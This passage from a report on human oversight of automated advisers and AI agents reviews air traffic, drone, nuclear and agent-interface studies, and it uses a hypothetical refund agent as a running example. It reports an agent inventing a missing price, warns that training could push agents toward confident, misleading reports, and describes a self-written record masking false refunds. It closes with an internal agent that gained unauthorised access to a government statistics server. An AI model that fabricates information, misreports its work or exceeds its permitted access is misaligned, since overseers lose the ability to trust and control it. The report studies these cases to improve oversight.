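The diagram would show the first aircraft's arrow just outside the triangle, although the two aircraft are on course to collide. Advice to carry on would look sound because the adviser and the diagram both rely on the broadcast. Only the radar picture would reveal the error, because the triangle would point at an empty spot behind the second aircraft. This mismatch would be about 5 degrees at first and 9 degrees by the time each aircraft was 20 nautical miles from the crossing. The researchers calculated that people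 could not see the mismatch when the aircraft were more than 50 nautical miles apart.

As with the water tank, the fault shows up only when someone compares two instruments. To make the comparison easier, the researchers added explicit means-ends links. Clicking on a triangle highlighted the aircraft it belonged to, and holding the mouse over an aircraft highlighted its triangle. There was some reason to expect this to help, because Ham and Yoon (2001) had compared three displays of a nuclear plant's cooling system and found that operators did better with the one that showed such links explicitly.

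The participants were 16 students and staff from Delft's aerospace faculty who knew the diagram well but had never worked as controllers. All of them had the diagram, and eight also had the explicit links. Each person completed four runs at three times normal speed, supervising simple and complex traffic with and without a position error. Each run presented four recommendations, one after another. Participants had 30 seconds to accept or reject each one, and if they did neither, the computer would carry it out. The researchers had written all the recommendations in advance but told participants that a computer generated them. In the runs with an error, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its true one, which made three of the four recommendations wrong.

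| Measure | Participants with explicit links, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis: naming the faulty aircraft and the type of error | Better in complex traffic (*p* = 0.046); no significant difference in simple traffic |
| Correctly accepting or rejecting advice | No significant difference |
| Time to respond | Longer in simple traffic with an error (*p* = 0.046); otherwise no significant difference |
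| Number of diagrams opened | Higher in simple traffic with an error (*p* = 0.035); otherwise no significant difference |
| Workload | No significant difference |

The improvement in diagnosis is the most encouraging result for constraint displays, but it is fragile. It comes from two groups of eight and only just reaches significance in one of many comparisons. Everyone worked with the diagram, so the experiment tested the links rather than the diagram.

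### Taking control instead of judging the advice

Participants who found the fault did not reliably refuse the advice that depended on it. Both groups often accepted wrong recommendations, partly because of a rule in the simulator. Participants could control an aircraft manually only after the computer had made a recommendation about it, whether they accepted or rejected that recommendation. Ten of the 16 participants treated the "accept" and "reject" buttons as a way to get control of the aircraft, which they then steered as they liked. "Accept" may have been the more convenient choice because its button was above the "reject" button.

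These participants did not necessarily agree with the advice they accepted. The researchers concluded that the accept and reject counts were a poor measure of whether people had detected the fault. The experiment therefore does not show whether the links improved decisions.

Some people saw that something was wrong but misjudged what it was. They thought the faulty aircraft was off to one side of its track, which would have made its triangle too wide or too narrow. If so, the advice was safe but left too much or too little room. They accepted it and then adjusted the aircraft's course to make it more efficient, but had to correct it again later because the real error remained. In the refund shop, an overseer might similarly notice too many payments, blame slow parcel records and let the agent continue.

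The way people used the links may also matter. Most participants moved the mouse over one aircraft after another to find its triangle. Clicking on the triangles near the advised course to find their aircraft would have been quicker. Only three people discovered this, and two of them were among the few who rejected nearly all the wrong advice. One person without the links did equally well, so these cases suggest that teaching this method is worth testing, but they don't establish that it works.

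The researchers saw a dilemma in these results, because a display that shows every workable solution lets people judge a recommendation but also gives them more reasons to prefer something else. In the runs where all the advice was sound, participants gave about 55% more commands than necessary. A supervisor who keeps replacing good decisions is not working well with the automation, even if they also catch the bad ones.

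### Understanding how the adviser works

People could find the position error without understanding how the adviser worked. Berning tested what people gain from knowing how an adviser works, using the rerouting display that also shows a path-planning algorithm's constraints. The display is built on a map of the points through which a controller could redirect an aircraft, with the unsafe areas in red. Ten students and staff at Delft answered questions about a route the algorithm proposed around a conflict.

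Participants had to identify the algorithm's goal or plan and say whether it favored the shortest route or the one with the most separation. They also had to explain why it had not considered a certain point and which settings would have to change for another point to become possible. They first saw only the map and the proposed route, then received information about the algorithm in three further stages.

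All participants answered the question about the goal or plan correctly from the start. On the other questions, correct answers and confidence both increased significantly as participants saw more of the algorithm's constraints. The map was not enough because a description of the airspace doesn't show whether a point that is safe for the aircraft lies outside the grid that the algorithm searches, or whether the algorithm requires more separation than the rules do.

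The order of the information also mattered. People identified the algorithm's strategy sooner if they first saw the alternative routes and their costs, but they predicted the effect of new settings better if they first saw the grid and the other limits on the search. A supervisor and an engineer might therefore need different displays of the same algorithm.

These results concern understanding, which may not lead to better decisions. Participants did not have to accept or reject a route, and the traffic did not move. They all saw the stages in the same order, from least to most information about the algorithm, and could revise their answers at each stage, so some of the improvement may have come from extra time. Berning also observed that participants concentrated on the algorithm and did not consider the traffic as a whole. This would be a serious drawback for a supervisor whose main task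 is to keep aircraft apart.

### The MAHALO trials

MAHALO, a European research project, gave professional air traffic controllers advice that came partly from machine learning. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports trials with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom provided usable data. The researchers varied how well the advice fitted each controller's own habits and how much explanation the screen showed.

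The researchers first recorded how each controller solved 36 conflicts between two aircraft. Several weeks later, the same controllers received advice from three sources:

- **Personal advice** imitated the individual controller. The researchers had planned to train a neural network for each person, but there was too little data, so they built these models by hand from patterns in the controller's solutions.
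- **Group advice** came from a neural network trained on the solutions of many controllers. Its input was an image of the solution space diagram, and its output was one of 16 categories of turn.
- **Optimised advice** ignored the controllers' habits. A program learned by trial and error how to adjust a conventional algorithm, mainly by changing how much separation it aimed for and how far ahead it looked.

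The screen presented the advice in one of three ways. The first showed only a line for the new heading, the second added the solution space diagram, and the third also added text giving the adviser's target separation. Unlike the 2017 experiment, this design compares advice with and without the diagram.

Westin and colleagues expected controllers to respond more favourably when they saw more information, but found no significant overall effect of the explanations. If anything, controllers responded less favourably when they saw more. The researchers suggest that the fuller explanations made it easier for controllers to see whether the advice would produce more or less separation than they would have chosen themselves.

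To explore this, they divided the controllers into two groups by how closely their usual separation matched that of the optimised advice. In one Italian scenario with the fullest explanation, the median change to the separation was zero in the closer group and 2.57 nautical miles in the other. The explanation seems to have helped controllers act on their preferences, which could make them either more or less likely to accept the advice.

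The effect of personal fit varied from one scenario to another:

| Trial and angle between the aircraft | Separation sought by the optimised advice | Advice that controllers agreed with more |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised, over personal and group |
| Italy, 134° | 7.7 nautical miles | No overall preference; it varied with the explanation |
| Sweden, 68° | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised, over group |
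| Sweden, 134° | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group, over optimised |

In the first row, controllers even rated the optimised advice as closer to their own preferences than the advice built to imitate them. Most had solved the same conflict in different ways when it was repeated, so there was often no stable habit to copy.

The trials offer little evidence about whether controllers can catch faulty advice. The researchers planted no unsafe advice, and they measured what controllers thought of the advice and how they changed it, not how many errors they caught. If a controller reduces a planned separation from 10.5 to 8 nautical miles, the separation is still well above the minimum of 5. The change may be a sensible saving or an unnecessary intervention, and the ratings cannot show which. In Italy, the controllers could modify advice but had no button to reject it outright.

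Westin and colleagues argue that transparency should aim to help people make an informed decision about the system's solution, not to get them to accept it. The project's design guidelines are less cautious. In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) conclude from the trials that transparency is unnecessary as long as the system "is doing the right thing". But a supervisor needs to find out whether it is. Personalised advice could make this harder, because a system that copies a controller's habits will also copy the bad ones, and the controller may not notice anything unusual.

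A related project, ARTIMATION, compared three ways of presenting computer-generated solutions to conflicts. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that 11 controllers and 10 students saw the solution alone, a heat map of possible solutions, or a step-by-step story that explained the choice. Experts doubted that the visual explanations would improve performance, and considered transparency more useful for planning than for urgent work. *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency* (Zou and Borst, 2026) notes that the controllers preferred to see the solution alone because they had so little time. They wanted explanations for training, but in real operations they wanted them hidden unless requested.

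### Supervising automated drone traffic

Drone traffic is closer to the oversight of AI agents, because there may soon be too many drones for people to steer individually. An automated system would plan their routes, and a person would supervise it, at least near airports. Researchers at Delft have designed displays for this work. *Ecological Collaborative Interface for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Traffic Management and Tower Control* (Janisch, van Aken and Borst, 2022) describes one for tower controllers to use alongside the automated system.

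A battery symbol shows a drone's supervisor how much charge is left. A constraint display can instead use an ellipse on the map to show the area through which the drone can fly and still reach its destination. If a proposed route leaves the ellipse, the supervisor can see immediately that the drone will not complete it. The ellipse narrows when the charge falls or the headwind increases, so it combines several constraints into one boundary that is easy to compare with the route.

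In *Exploring the Limits of Uncrewed and Crewed Air Traffic Segregation*, Janisch, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested whether tower controllers could keep drones and crewed aircraft apart by closing parts of the airspace to drones and commanding drones directly. Ten controllers used a prototype that let them do both. Zou and Borst cite this experiment and an earlier one as signs that supervising drones may need a dedicated person, because it does not fit well with a controller's other duties.

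Zou and Borst then asked 12 controllers and 12 drone experts what they would want to see. Their questionnaire covered 20 kinds of information, which they divided into three classes:

- **Operational information** describes the proposed route, its purpose and its expected outcome, such as the smallest distance to another aircraft.
- **Domain information** covers constraints, including battery range, wind and the required separation.
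- **Engineering information** shows how the algorithm searched for a route and compared the alternatives.

Both groups rated operational information significantly more useful than engineering information. One controller wanted to know the disadvantages of a route but added, "I don't think how it finds this route is useful." Participants were also less interested in raw wind data than in most other constraints. Zou and Borst suggest that it would be more useful to show how the wind affects the drones, for instance by marking areas where it is too strong for them to fly.

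Engineering information received higher ratings for a scenario in which the automation failed. This is limited support for looking inside the AI system, because the algorithm in that scenario had found no route at all. Such a failure is obvious, and the supervisor only needs to find out why it happened. The questionnaire did not include a case where the algorithm proposed a plausible route based on a mistake, which the supervisor would first have to notice.

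The answers show preferences rather than performance, since nobody supervised live traffic for this study. People may also ask for information that would not help them or overlook information that would. One preference does match behaviour in the 2017 experiment. When Zou and Borst asked how participants would like to intervene, more than half of each group ranked direct control of the drones first, ahead of closing airspace or giving the algorithm new limits. Direct control would be the hardest of these options to use with hundreds of drones in the air.

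### Nuclear control rooms

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three studies under more realistic conditions, with licensed nuclear plant crews working in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. The displays showed what the automation was responsible for, what it was doing and what effects it had, so all three studies concerned agent transparency in a broad sense.

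The first two studies dealt with automation of individual components, such as controllers that regulate equipment and interlocks that block unsafe actions. Making this automation visible appeared to improve the crews' performance. In the third study, the automation took over executing operating procedures and had its own displays. The researchers did not find the same benefits, and they warn designers not to assume that transparency will work for automation that acts as an agent.

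In the refund shop, the payment service that rejects a refund without a warehouse scan resembles an interlock, and the language model that reads messages and decides what to do next resembles the procedure automation. This evidence gives the shop good reason to show overseers when and why the payment service has blocked something. There is less support for showing them a running account of the agent's plans and actions.

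The comparison is imperfect. Engineers had specified the procedure automation step by step, so its displays could describe accurately what it was doing, yet the benefits did not reappear. A language model's account of its own plans may be inaccurate, which would make those benefits even harder to achieve. The third study also used separate displays for the automation, so the kind of automation may not be the only reason its result differed.

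### From flight paths to learned behaviour

Air traffic control is an unusually favourable setting for constraint displays. A controller who knows where two aircraft are and how they are moving can use geometry to work out how close they will come. The required separation is a rule, but it is precise and everyone agrees on it. The controller's main choices, heading and speed, need only two dimensions, so they fit into a single picture.

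A refund agent has a less orderly set of options. It can pay in full, pay in part, refuse, ask for a photograph or pass the case to a colleague, and no diagram contains all of these. A display of refunds and returns could still show the overseer that a payment has no matching returned parcel, but it could not show every acceptable alternative. Overseers could use it to check the agent, but they would get less help finding a better solution. This might also reduce the temptation to take over that was seen in the 2017 experiment.

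Constraint displays may help more with some faults of a learned system than with the faults in that experiment. There, the adviser and the diagram used the same false position, so the diagram made bad advice look good. If a neural network misjudged a conflict from correct data, the diagram would be correct and would show that the advice was wrong. For example, a recommendation to slow the crossing aircraft to only 450 knots would leave the arrow visibly inside the triangle. Controllers would probably notice this more easily than a misaligned triangle, although none of these experiments tested it.

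Errors were also far more common than they would be in a useful AI system. Six of the 16 recommendations each participant received were wrong, and the researchers had warned everyone to expect faulty position data. If only one recommendation in 1,000 were wrong, a person working at the experiment's pace would see one about every 13.5 hours. People who have seen hundreds of good recommendations may stop checking, even if the display is clear.

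None of these studies tested whether people could catch the faults of a learned system. MAHALO came closest because a trained neural network produced its group advice, but that network could only choose between 16 categories of turn. A direct test would use unsafe advice that a trained network had actually produced, mixed at a low rate with sound advice from the same network. Some controllers would see the solution space diagram and others only the recommended heading. The researchers would count separately how often each group refused unsafe advice, overruled sound advice, and correctly identified what was wrong.

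## Whether displays of behaviour and uncertainty help people oversee language-model agents

An agent that works in software has no flight path to draw. It may search a website, fill in a spreadsheet and send a message within a few minutes, and its overseer sees mostly text. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) identifies "visible thoughts, plans, and actions" as a design pattern in agent interfaces. Designers could also show how sure the agent is, or show the state of whatever it acts on. In the refund shop, an overseer might see:

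| What the display shows | Example | Does it rest on a work domain model? |
|---|---|---|
| Actions taken | "Looked up the order, then paid $49" | No |
| The agent's stated reasons | "The customer's parcel has arrived" | No |
| The agent's uncertainty | "80% sure that this refund is due" | No |
| State of the environment | 180 refunds paid, 120 products returned | Yes |

The last display needs a model of the domain because someone first has to work out that refunds and returns should balance. An accurate list of actions may not give the overseer a standard for judging them. Nearly all experiments with language-model agents have tested displays that describe the agent.

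### Reading through an agent's steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Magentic-UI's interface lists the agent's plan, actions and reasons, with summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology firm and had some knowledge of agents.

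In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They could edit the agent's plan or take over the browser, but many of the results were still wrong:

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and made one up. Three participants noticed, but none found the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Many participants found the text repetitive and hard to return to after working on something else.

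The failed pizza order shows why the environment matters. The participant had added two side dishes, and the agent's log recorded three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two items. Comparing the log with the cart would have exposed the error, as with the meters on the water tank.

### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

The researchers then tried three shorter summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A "citation" summary gave a short written justification of the answer, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants saw finished tasks and judged whether each answer was correct.

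| Summary | Success with wrong answers | Success with correct answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best but took longest. Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan can still fail at a single step, and a flowchart tends to hide that step. But participants also felt lost when a summary included too little about the process.

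For the third study, the researchers therefore linked a specification to the full log and highlighted the relevant passages. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with a version of the standard one. Half the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Standard interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
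| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The number of wrong answers caught can be calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people accepted with the new interface but rejected with the standard one. The new interface seems to have made people faster, but with so few participants, the data are also compatible with no effect. The evidence that it increased misplaced confidence is slightly stronger. Participants could browse the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

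The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers put a green tick next to each requirement that the agent's own log listed as met, so a requirement could get a tick without having been met. The checklist was like a level gauge that shows the pump controller's target level instead of the actual level. The checklist's requirements resemble constraints, since they specify what must be true of a good result, but an overseer would need independent evidence that the result meets them.

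Participants also struggled to judge what the agent had left out. One said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." A log records what an agent did, so it has no entry for a website the agent never visited. The refund hierarchy has an advantage here, because a customer who is owed money appears in the shop's records whether or not the agent has acted.

However, many tasks have no settled standard. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and considered that good enough. Others changed their minds about what they wanted after seeing the menu. An analyst cannot model such preferences in advance, as they could a refund policy, because people discover them while ordering.

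### Finding information and finding errors

Other researchers have made agents' logs easier to navigate. In a test of *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done. They were faster with AgentGUI than with a standard dashboard on all five types of question, and significantly faster on two. For example, they answered questions about the agent's output files 74 seconds sooner. But they only had to look up information, not decide whether the agent had done the right thing.

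*From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's work as a branching diagram. A user can return to an earlier point and start a new branch with new instructions. In the worked example, the diagram highlights three failures that produced error messages: a service that refused further requests, a command that was too long, and an invalid tool call. An agent that reads the wrong customer's order gets no error message, so such a diagram may have nothing to highlight.

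*MUSE* (2026) arranges the log of a data-science agent into several levels of detail and lets users ask questions about it. A controlled study suggested that this can make users more efficient, confident and trusting, though greater trust is an improvement only if the agent is trustworthy. The tool also gives warnings, but these depend on rules that its designers wrote in advance and may miss other kinds of error. Ecological interface design was meant to avoid relying on designers to foresee faults.

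An overseer who spots an error must still decide whether to step in. *When to Intervene?* (2026) collected 1,403 errors by agents that browsed the web, edited documents and worked across several applications. The agents recovered from 725 of them, or 52%, without help. Interrupting at every error would therefore have been unnecessary about half the time, but never interrupting would have left the other 678 uncorrected. In the refund shop, the overseer could let the agent correct a failed search but should stop a wrong payment before the money leaves.

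### The proposal to use ecological design

The 2024 paper *Ironies of Generative AI* introduced the idea of applying ecological interface design to generative AI. Its suggestions include a display with several levels of abstraction, so that a programmer could move between a rough outline of a program and its detailed code, and a display of how suggested code would affect the rest of the program. The paper supports the approach with earlier results from aviation, medicine and driving, but includes no experiment of its own.

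No test of the proposal appears to have been published since then, either for the programming assistants it mainly discusses or for language-model agents. MUSE also has several levels, but unlike those of an abstraction hierarchy, they summarise the agent's steps without explaining their purpose. For example, "Processed 180 refunds" summarises 180 payments but leaves out that the shop should pay only for goods that have been returned.

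People who run agents already use some constraints from the environment, though more as barriers than as displays. In *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) analysed early Reddit discussions of OpenClaw, a system people use to run their own agents. Users largely treated oversight as setting permissions, limiting what an agent could execute, and having ways to undo its actions.

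### What domain experts asked for

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports workshops on what people who will oversee AI systems think they need. The 12 participants had experience of grading in computer science or psychology and worked in four groups of three. Each had 20 minutes to check the grades a language model had given to 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. The AI graded individual answers and did not carry out long tasks, so the workshops are only indirect evidence about agents.

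Most participants began by grading everything again themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One group blamed the layout, which looked so much like an ordinary exam that they graded as they usually would. Participants in the 2017 air traffic experiment had likewise taken control of aircraft instead of judging the advice. The graders later preferred to check only some answers, such as those with no points or full points, unusual answers, and cases where a student might fail because of an AI mistake.

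After this exercise, the groups discussed what they needed and built paper models of a better interface. Faas and colleagues identified four requirements:

- **A clear role.** Two groups deliberately left out buttons for accepting or rejecting each grade, because these would invite people to check every test.
- **Understanding of the AI.** Participants wanted to know its strengths, weaknesses and reasoning, and three of the four groups asked for accuracy figures or scores showing how certain it was.
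- **Meaningful work.** Some wanted to protect students from unfair failure or add helpful comments.
- **Contact with others.** One group proposed a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with other tutors, and another wanted a cartoon penguin that danced when a student did well.

These are wishes, and nobody tested whether the interfaces would help people find more errors. The penguin might even increase bias, which the researchers warn a human-like AI could do. One participant planned to begin with the grades the AI was least confident about, "where they need me most". That would be a good strategy if the AI's confidence reliably predicted its mistakes.

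### Calibration

An AI system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of all the steps that an agent calls 80% certain, 80% should be correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual measure, expected calibration error. Researchers group the predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps according to the size of the groups:

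calibration error = sum of (share of predictions in the group × |accuracy − confidence|)

In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 100 steps and marks 20 of them as uncertain. It makes 10 errors, 4 of them in the marked steps.

| Steps | Number | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as uncertain | 20 | 4 | 80% |
| Not marked | 80 | 6 | 92.5% |

An overseer who checks only the 20 marked steps out of 100, and recognises every error in them, finds four of the ten errors with 20% of the effort of checking every step. Checking 20 steps at random would find two errors on average, so the marks double the number found. But the overseer still misses six errors.

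Better calibration would not necessarily help. Suppose that the agent states a confidence of 90% for the marked steps and 99% for the others. Its calibration error is:

0.2 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.8 × |0.925 − 0.99| = 0.072

If the agent instead states 80% and 92.5%, the calibration error is zero, but the same six errors are still in the unmarked steps. An agent that states 90% for all 100 steps is also perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help the overseer choose which steps to check. For that, the agent's confidence must also differ between right and wrong steps, a property called discrimination.

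*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) points out that methods for single answers do not capture how uncertainty builds up over the many steps of a long task. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 50 steps right, and its errors are independent, it has only a 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% chance of making no errors. The chance of a correct final result may be higher, because agents correct some of their own mistakes.

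*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains an agent to estimate, at each step, whether the whole task will succeed. The agent already attempts each task several times during training, so the results can serve as the correct answers for these estimates without extra runs. In these experiments, even a weak agent's confidence became a reliable early sign of the outcome. An overseer could use this confidence to decide which running agents to look at first, though it would not identify the faulty step.

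Without such training, agents tend to be overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success on tasks where they succeeded only 22% of the time. Asking an agent to look for bugs in its work, instead of simply assessing it, gave the best calibration. Agents tended to distinguish successes from failures better before starting a task than after finishing it, although the difference was not always significant. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks, with calibration errors between 0.24 and 0.66. Asking for more detailed accounts of uncertainty slightly lowered the average success rate across five models, from 28.6% to 27.0%.

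### How often models guess

Current models differ greatly in whether they admit that they do not know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. What it calls the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not fully correct:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

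At high effort, the rate is 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a rate of 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The firm has since removed some easy questions from the test, so the September figures are not directly comparable with the later ones.

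These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and never give partly correct answers. The model with a rate of 4% gives about 2 wrong answers to the other 40 questions and declines 38, while the model with a rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16. An overseer can be fairly confident in an answer from the first model, since only 2 of its 62 answers are wrong, compared with 24 of 84 (29%) for the second.

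The questions test factual recall, so the rates may not carry over to an agent's choice of actions. But they show that a missing warning is much more informative with some models than with others. A shop that replaces the model behind its agent would have to measure again how reliable the new model's expressions of doubt are. Tools that read a model's internal activity might eventually provide a better signal than the model's own statements.

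The overseer could also combine the two approaches. In the 100-step example, software could compare every payment with the warehouse records, including payments the agent was confident about, while the overseer reviewed the marked steps. The comparison would catch only those of the six remaining errors that conflict with the records. It would miss a misleading reply to a customer, for example, because the reply would not create a mismatch between the payments and the records.

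### How oversight wears down the overseer

All these displays require someone to keep paying attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current practice damages the abilities people need for oversight. Since developers cannot test every sequence of an agent's actions in advance, people have to supervise the agent as it works. But the same person must often do their own task, follow a rapid stream of text and approve one request after another. After enough routine approvals, people stop reading the requests.

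Skills also decline when people do not use them. A programmer who no longer writes code becomes slower to see what is wrong with an agent's code, and a beginner may never learn to see it. This extends Bainbridge's argument that operators of automated systems who rarely do the work themselves are poorly prepared when they have to step in.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of success when they train the next version of an agent. If tired users approve any report that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce such reports. Users then become even less likely to check carefully, although no developer intended this.

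Research on complacency with older automation goes back decades, but the evidence on language-model agents consists largely of small studies and personal accounts. One often-cited result, reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model, comes from a study of essay writing. The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper does not test it.

The paper sorts its remedies into six groups. In the refund shop, they might look like this:

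| Group | Aim | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Make people think before they approve | The overseer records a decision before seeing the agent's |
| Decision design | Save attention for questions that need judgement | Software checks the warehouse scans, and the overseer reviews unusual cases in batches |
| Behavioural monitoring | Measure how well oversight is working | The shop plants a few bad refunds and counts how many the overseer catches |
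| Training and exercises | Preserve skill and healthy doubt | The overseer regularly handles complaints without the agent |
| Workload and scheduling | Limit fatigue | Staff take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | Give people the competence and motivation to object | The overseer's pay does not depend on the number of refunds approved |

Work domain analysis could help most directly with decision design, because it identifies properties that software can check without human judgement. Several of the other remedies are organisational, and no display can provide them.

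Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs are necessary but argue that they will not solve the problem, because people need attention and skill to use an explanation, and an explanation can itself lead them to trust a wrong answer. The increase in misplaced confidence in Grunde-McLaughlin's third study is consistent with this argument. Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, arguing that agents demand much more continuous attention. A search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts and asks for permission along the way.

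The remedies also have drawbacks. People may dislike interfaces that slow them down, and an employer could use data on how carefully staff check an agent to judge their overall performance. Planting errors does measure directly how well the overseer catches them. If the shop plants 20 bad refunds in a month and the overseer catches 12, the shop knows that the overseer is missing about 40% of errors of that kind. But the shop can plant only errors that somebody has already thought of, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that the overseer could catch an unforeseen fault.

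## What a display of the task environment can miss

A display of the task environment can reveal unforeseen faults only if the records are sound, the agent stays within the part of the world the analyst described, and nothing interferes with the display. Even then, it shows only the present, and an overseer also wants to know what the agent will do next.

### Too few meters

The funnel display of the water tank needs three readings: inflow, outflow and level. Suppose the tank has no outlet meter. The designer can still draw the funnel by calculating the outflow from the other two readings:

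outflow = inflow − change in volume = 5 − 0 = 5 litres per second

In fact only 3 litres a second are flowing through the outlet, and the other 2 are leaking. The display looks normal because the designer used conservation of mass to calculate the missing outflow figure, so that figure can never violate the law. An operator with separate dials would at least see that nobody was measuring the outflow.

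Reising and Sanderson (2004) tested how much instrumentation matters in a simulated pasteurisation plant. They compared an ecological display with a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments, each with either full or minimal instrumentation. Fault diagnosis was best with the ecological display and full instrumentation. Minimal instrumentation made diagnosis worse on both displays, but much more so on the ecological one. Diagnosis with the ecological display was then slightly worse than with the conventional diagram, though this difference was not significant.

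Borst and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that ecological displays can cope with faulty sensors, and conclude from it that a display should contain all the relevant information. The result also implies that a shop that builds a refund display on sparse records may gain nothing over an ordinary list of payments.

Noisy measurements seem to do less harm. In *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013) used a later version of the two-reservoir plant and gradually increased the noise in some of its sensors. One group had an ecological display, and the other had a display with one indicator for each sensor. The ecological group reached its targets significantly faster at every level of noise. It also had fewer and shorter swings around the target.

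The two experiments are compatible, because random noise is easier to deal with than a missing or biased reading. If an inlet meter has a typical random error of 0.5 litres a second, the average of 100 independent readings has a typical error of only:

0.5 / √100 = 0.05 litres per second

If a meter always reads 0.5 too high, the average of 100 readings will also be 0.5 too high, and averaging cannot supply a reading for a pipe that has no meter. A shop's records are more likely to contain missing scans and duplicate entries than random noise, so St-Cyr and colleagues' result is only mildly reassuring for refunds.

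The arrangement of the readings matters too. Borst and colleagues describe an experiment by Burns (2000) on a simulated power plant. People noticed faults soonest on a display that did little to combine the readings, but they diagnosed them fastest and most accurately on the display that combined the readings most. A shop might therefore use a simple alarm to draw attention to a mismatch and a more integrated display to help find the cause.

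### Records that the agent writes itself

A returns record that the refund agent fills in has the same flaw as the calculated outflow. Suppose the shop lets the agent mark parcels as received. On the day of the 60 unjustified refunds, the agent marks 180 parcels as received and pays 180 refunds. The two totals match, so the display looks normal. This need not mean the agent is hiding anything, since the same misreading could cause both the false entry and the payment.

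In the air traffic experiment with the position error, only the radar gave an independent position. The shop's equivalent of the radar is a warehouse scanner whose records the agent can read but not change.

The shop could also count its stock. Suppose it starts the day with 500 products, ships 200, and puts all returned products back on the shelf. If 180 had really come back, the shelf would now hold:

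500 − 200 + 180 = 480 products

The staff count 420 because only 120 came back. The agent can add entries to the database but can't add products to the shelf, so the count exposes the 60 false entries. But theft or a counting mistake could cause the same gap, so the staff would still have to investigate.

Supporters of modelling the environment can reply that analysts can find such weaknesses in advance. An earlier paper, *Work Domain Analysis of a Pasteurization Plant*, used abstraction hierarchies to examine how unreliable or faulty sensors affect the information that reaches an operator. An analyst could likewise check where each quantity in the refund hierarchy comes from and whether the agent can alter it. This takes effort but requires no knowledge of how the language model works internally.

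The analyst must also look at how people use the equipment. If the warehouse staff scan a replacement label whenever the agent tells them a parcel has arrived, the scanner's records are no longer independent of the agent.

### A breach outside the expected boundary

A refund agent works with a short list of databases and services, but an agent that searches the internet has no such obvious boundary. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

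The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved public and non-public files from the Medicare statistics portal, which belongs to the government agency Services Australia, and created a small test file on the server.

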